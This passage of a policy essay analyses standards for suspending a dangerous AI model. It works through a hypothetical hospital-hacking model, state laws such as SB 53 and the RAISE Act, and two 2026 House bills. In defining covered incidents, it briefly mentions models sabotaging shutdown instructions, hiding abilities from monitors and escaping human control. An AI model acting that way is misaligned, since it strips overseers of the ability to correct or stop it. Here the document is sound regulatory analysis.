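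A cheaper order may be better still, and an authority needs less evidence for it. Suppose the developer could instead check the identity of anyone who asks for help breaking into a network, which would prevent 50% of the harm and cost $3 million. The net gain would be $22 million, compared with $6 million for the suspension, and the break-even probability would fall to 0.06%.

Marginal risk affects the result through *s*, the share of the harm that a suspension would prevent. If criminals could get the same help just as quickly from a rival model, suspending one company's model would prevent almost none of the harm, however severe the attack. Suspending every model with the same ability would prevent more, but it would disrupt users more because they would have nothing to switch to. The share also depends on what the developer does during the 30-day suspension. If it fixes nothing, criminals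 can wait until the suspension ends.

### How likely, and how sure

The authority's 0.5% estimate of the chance of a mass attack is an average of two possibilities. Suppose the officials think there is an 80% chance that the simulated network was too easy, which would put the chance of an attack at only 0.05%, and a 20% chance that the test is a good guide, which would put it at 2.3%. The suspension loses $21 million in the first case and gains $114 million in the second. It therefore gains $6 million on average, even though it is probably a mistake.

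How likely the harm must be is therefore separate from how sure the authority must be of its estimate. A law that required a mass attack to be more likely than not would need a *p* above 50%, 125 times the break-even level. Under a standard like the one in the Benzene case, the authority would only have to show that *p* is more likely than not above 0.4%. It would still fail, because it gives the higher estimate only a 20% chance of being right.

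But officials can often reduce their uncertainty by gathering evidence. Suppose a test on a realistic network would take a week, cost $1 million, and settle which estimate was right.

| What the authority does | Average net gain |
|---|---|
| Suspends the model for 30 days | $6 million |
| Tests for a week, then suspends for the other 23 days if the test confirms the danger | $16.5 million |
| Suspends at once, tests for a week, and lifts the order if the test clears the model | $17.9 million |
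| Requires identity checks for 30 days | $22 million |

A real test would leave some doubt, which would lower the two middle figures. But the comparison explains why many laws allow short temporary orders on weak evidence and require more evidence to extend them. Identity checks do best because they waste only $500,000 if the network was too easy.

The formula's one serious weakness is that an official could use it to justify suspending any model by imagining a large enough catastrophe. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of a $100 trillion disaster, 60% of it preventable, would justify spending up to $60 million. To prevent officials from doing this, the law has to set a minimum quality for the estimate, as the court did in *Pfizer*.

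### Waiting for harm

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, writing that the state's approach must be "based on empirical evidence and science" (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*). Members of Congress from California had opposed the bill, saying there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should leave existing rules alone until they understand the marginal risks of AI.

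The newsletter Transformer quotes Newsom as saying that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but he objected to rules that rest on speculation. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest version of that objection. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they call it "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, because there are no past cases to check the estimates against.

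In the hospital example, the suspension is no longer worthwhile if an official changes the 0.5% to 0.3%. Nobody can prove either figure wrong, but the users' losses are certain. An official can therefore decide the result by choosing the figure, and may do so out of fear or under political pressure.

However, an official who leaves the model on sale for lack of data is also assuming a probability, because they are acting as if the chance of a mass attack were below 0.4%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), makes a similar point about developers, who already decide implicitly how much risk is acceptable every time they release a model.

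A clean record is also weak evidence when disasters are rare. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth in 1986. Even with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on each flight, the chance of nine successful missions would have been almost 39%.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is also stronger for some dangers than for others. Nobody has ever lost control of a superintelligent machine, so any probability assigned to that is largely a matter of judgment. There is more evidence about cyberattacks. Criminals regularly launch them against hospitals, developers record attempts to misuse their models, and laboratories can measure how well a model breaks into networks. An estimate based on these sources is more than a guess, even though it may be wrong by a factor of five.

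Casper and colleagues cite past calls for more evidence as a warning. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and industries later used similar language about acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. The warnings of harm turned out to be right in all of these cases, so the cases do not show how often such warnings are right. They give good reason to ask who benefits from a call for more evidence, but little reason to assume that the caller is wrong.

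### Collecting evidence first

Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a required nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that weak scientific evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, since these rules produce the missing evidence.

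The paper lists 15 goals for such rules. Developers would register their most advanced models, assess the risks and allow outside assessments, monitor models after release, document how to shut them down, and report serious incidents. Governments would see these documents in full, and the public would see redacted versions. Courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors, which would reward the more careful companies.

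The paper proposes making these duties compulsory, with good reason. A company that writes down a danger creates evidence that a plaintiff can use against it. The paper quotes legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later implicate the company. Without a duty to document, it may be safest for a company's lawyers to know less about such dangers.

Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers took a more cautious position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). They reserved "a high evidentiary standard" for "highly committal" policy, and proposed milestones such as listing risks and researching the marginal risk of each. Casper and colleagues call the milestones "unworkably vague" and note that five of the 17 had industry ties that the article did not list. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it does not refute the argument. Both groups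 would require more evidence for a ban than for a reporting duty, so their positions are closer than their tone suggests.

The largest developers have already promised to do much of the paperwork that the industry may complain about. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that month. The accord commits their companies to internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. But it is voluntary, so it gives a regulator little to enforce.

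A second worry is that the evidence will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers, and that a democracy should not be protected from information. That answers the worry, but a duty to produce evidence does not settle what an official should do once it arrives, and the model stays on sale in the meantime. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, for example, had evidence of the bank's problems but acted too late.

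### Agreeing the threshold in advance

One way to prevent this delay is to decide beforehand how to respond to a given test result. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains these *if-then commitments* in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank. A developer promises to have specific safeguards in place if a model has a particular dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they are not ready.

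His main example is a model that could guide a malicious person through making a weapon of mass destruction, with a substantial chance of success. The developer could release such a model only if a determined person would reliably fail to get this help from the released version. The developer would also have to store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. If it could do neither, it should not even keep the model.

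People who disagree about whether or when AI will gain a capability can accept the same commitment, because those who expect the capability soon will expect the safeguards soon, and those who think it will never arrive lose little beyond the cost of testing. The commitment also gives developers a deadline for their safety work.

It is much harder to tell whether a model has the capability. Laboratory trials with novices are slow and expensive, so most tests are quizzes that are easier than the real task. A model that fails the quiz probably lacks the capability, but one that passes may still lack it. Karnofsky suggests starting safeguards when tests indicate that the capability is near. This makes sense when unnecessary safeguards do much less harm than a missed danger, as with the identity checks.

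To decide where to put the threshold, Koessler and colleagues would start from the amount of risk that society will accept. Other industries express acceptable risk in numbers. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

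Regulators could then convert the acceptable risk into a capability threshold. In the hospital example, a success rate of six in ten corresponds to a 0.5% chance of a mass attack. If the chance rose in proportion to the success rate, the break-even level would be about five successes in ten for a suspension and less than one in ten for identity checks. But the chance may not rise proportionally, since a model that usually fails may be useless to criminals. Because risk estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend using them to inform capability thresholds but not to determine them.

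Fixing the risk threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, once a profitable model is ready, that the model's risk is acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to estimate the risk as low. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate each step towards the harm, so that nobody can manipulate the overall estimate, and having regulators check the results.

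Who writes the commitment also matters. Transformer describes three options: companies make voluntary promises, governments require companies to write and follow their own plans, or governments write the plans. It prefers the second, which SB 1047 took, because competition tempts companies to break voluntary promises and officials do not yet know enough to write good thresholds. But a company writing its own plan may choose a threshold it never expects to reach.

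Companies sometimes hold a model back on their own judgment. According to Lau and colleagues, OpenAI announced on September 28, 2026, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. A regulator might have struggled to gather enough evidence to order this, but a company that sets its own standard can also relax it.

### Making the developer prove safety

Under *approval regulation*, a company may not sell a product until it has shown the product is safe. *Governing AI R&D*, by Mark and Scher (2025), examines how American law would treat this kind of regulation for AI, using aircraft certification, drug approval and nuclear licensing as templates. Under such a system, a developer might need permission to train a model, publish its weights or sell access to it.

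The developer knows its model best and can test it most easily, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the developer. Mark and Scher also point out that governments tend to build systems that require this kind of proof after a disaster. The United States created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Mark and Scher doubt that a society could recover in the same way from a disaster caused by an AI system that surpassed human intelligence.

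Shifting the burden of proof to the developer may change less than people expect. In the hospital example, the authority cannot show that the risk is more likely than not above the break-even level, while the developer could show that it is more likely than not below it, because there is an 80% chance that the network was too easy. The model stays on sale whoever bears the burden. The burden decides the case when the evidence is evenly balanced or missing, for example because the developer never ran the test or will not share the result. This is common with AI models, so the shift would still matter.

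To suspend the model on these facts, the law would also have to raise the standard of proof, for instance to 95%. The authority would then suspend models like this one even though four out of five did not justify it. For some dangers, developers may be unable to provide such proof, as METR's review of Anthropic's report suggests. Drug approval works because companies and regulators broadly agree on how to run a clinical trial, but there is no such agreement on how to show that a model will never pursue aims of its own. It would be better to make developers prove claims they can test, such as that an identity check stops people who use false names.

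Approval would also face constitutional challenges in the United States. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covers the algorithms behind a model and the text that people create with it, but not the weights. They expect courts to accept an approval system with proper procedural safeguards. Congress would have to create it by statute, since courts will not let an agency claim such a large power under an old law. They see slow rule-making as the largest obstacle, because new models appear faster than agencies can write rules.

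### What the states chose

SB 1047 combined several of these approaches. It would have made developers write and follow safety plans and forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties. California's attorney general could have sued before anyone was hurt if a violation created an imminent threat to public safety, and a judge would have decided whether to stop the model.

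The state laws that followed mainly require companies to produce evidence. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that the act will cover developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, give them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 is similar but will also be the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

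Under these laws a state can punish a late report or a missing framework without forecasting any harm, much as a data protection authority can punish a missing legal basis. This makes cases easier to prove, but a dangerous model can stay on the market if its developer has filed the required documents. The laws also depend on competent auditors. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors.

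### Two bills in Congress

Two U.S. House bills from July 2026 would let officials stop a model. The *FRONTIER Act* would allow them to act on a forecast, while the *AI Kill Switch Act* would require an incident first.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary |
| Trigger | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | A "covered incident has occurred" |
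| Standard of proof | "Adequate evidence" at the first hearing | Not stated |
| Burden of proof | On the Commerce Secretary | Not stated |
| Possible orders | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Stop the model, or cut off users |
| Duration | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | No limit stated |
| Court review | Final orders only, for arbitrary decisions | Petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days |

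Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon "that is not publicly available", a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from human control. The definition closely follows SB 53, where it helps determine what developers must disclose, but the federal bill would use it to decide what the government may ban.

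"Imminent catastrophic risk" means "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires only the risk to be present or impending, not the disaster, so "imminent" adds very little. Any model that poses a foreseeable and material risk today would qualify, even if the attack might be years away. A developer would answer that Congress must have meant something by "imminent", and would probably cite *Clapper*, where the Supreme Court required a threatened injury to be "certainly impending". Since *Loper Bright*, judges would settle this themselves rather than defer to an agency's interpretation.

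The bill also addresses marginal risk. It excludes information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if they can find it "from a source other than a foundation model", its term for a general-purpose model. A developer therefore could not defend itself, as Anthropic did in June, by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answers.

Another part of the FRONTIER Act contains a test similar to the decision rule. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safeguards are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. But this test compares only total benefits with total risk, so a model could pass without inexpensive improvements that would make it safer. Suppose the hospital model is worth $200 million a month to its users and its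 risk comes to 0.5% of $10 billion, or $50 million. It would pass, even though a $3 million identity check would remove half of that risk.

The emergency power has no such balancing test. The outside organisation must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination", even without a technical assessment. Unless the danger is too urgent, the developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order. It can then ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define that phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, a much lower standard than "more likely than not".

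No court could review the order, except on constitutional grounds, until the Secretary made it final, which could take up to 45 days. A 30-day suspension could therefore begin and end without a judge seeing the evidence. The hearing gives the developer some protection, but the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, would conduct it. A final order would need a written finding, and renewing it would need a new one.

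The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains that this would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would be an improvement on the June shutdown. However, Commerce justified that order by the danger that foreign military intelligence would use the models, and a future Secretary could claim the same ground instead. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets.

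The AI Kill Switch Act would cover models that would cost more than $100 million in computing to build, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to shut their models down. Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after a *covered incident* outside structured testing. One kind is unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The others are sabotage of a shutdown instruction, a model hiding its abilities or actions from monitors, and a "loss-of-control scenario".

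The last of these is very broad, covering a model that pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". That could describe an assistant that misreads a request and books the wrong flight. So the bill could allow an order over a trivial mistake but not over a model about to cause a disaster. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, which should prevent the most absurd results. The exclusion for structured testing could also cause problems, because many of the intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 began in tests. The government could argue that a test stops being structured when the model reaches a real company's computers, but the bill does not settle the point.

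Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with five cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). He drew it from a wider bill, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In September, Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

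### One suspension under different standards

Suppose the developer of the hospital model has published every document and filed every report the law requires, and nobody has used the model in a real attack. The authority still estimates a 0.5% chance of a mass attack, with the same doubts about its test, and expects that such an attack would kill more than 50 people. It wants to suspend the model for 30 days.

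| Standard | Suspension allowed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | Yes, narrowly | $30 million of benefit against $24 million of cost |
| Observed harm | No | No attack has happened |
| Harm more likely than not | No | The chance is 0.5% |
| Risk above break-even, more likely than not | No | The authority is only 20% sure |
| Agreed threshold of five successes in ten | Yes | The model succeeded six times in ten |
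| Developer must show acceptable risk, more likely than not | No | The developer can show 80% |
| Developer must show acceptable risk with 95% confidence | Yes | 80% is not enough |
| SB 1047 | Perhaps | A judge would have to find an unreasonable risk and an imminent threat |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | No | The developer has met its duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably | A "material" risk may exist now, and no court reviews a provisional order |
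| AI Kill Switch Act | No | No covered incident has occurred |

Small changes to the facts would change some of these answers but not others. If the model had succeeded three times in ten and the chance of a mass attack were half as large, the decision rule and the agreed threshold would both forbid the suspension. The Commerce Secretary could still try to order it, because the FRONTIER Act does not set a minimum size for a material risk.

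If a criminal had used the model to do $5 million of damage to one hospital, a regulator waiting for observed harm could act. The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not apply, because the damage would be far below $100 million and the model would have pursued the goal its user gave it. The government could argue, however, that the developer never intended that goal.

Identity checks are better than a suspension in all of these versions. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary order them, because an order can limit its restrictions to cases where specified safeguards are missing. But the bill does not require the Secretary to choose them over a suspension.
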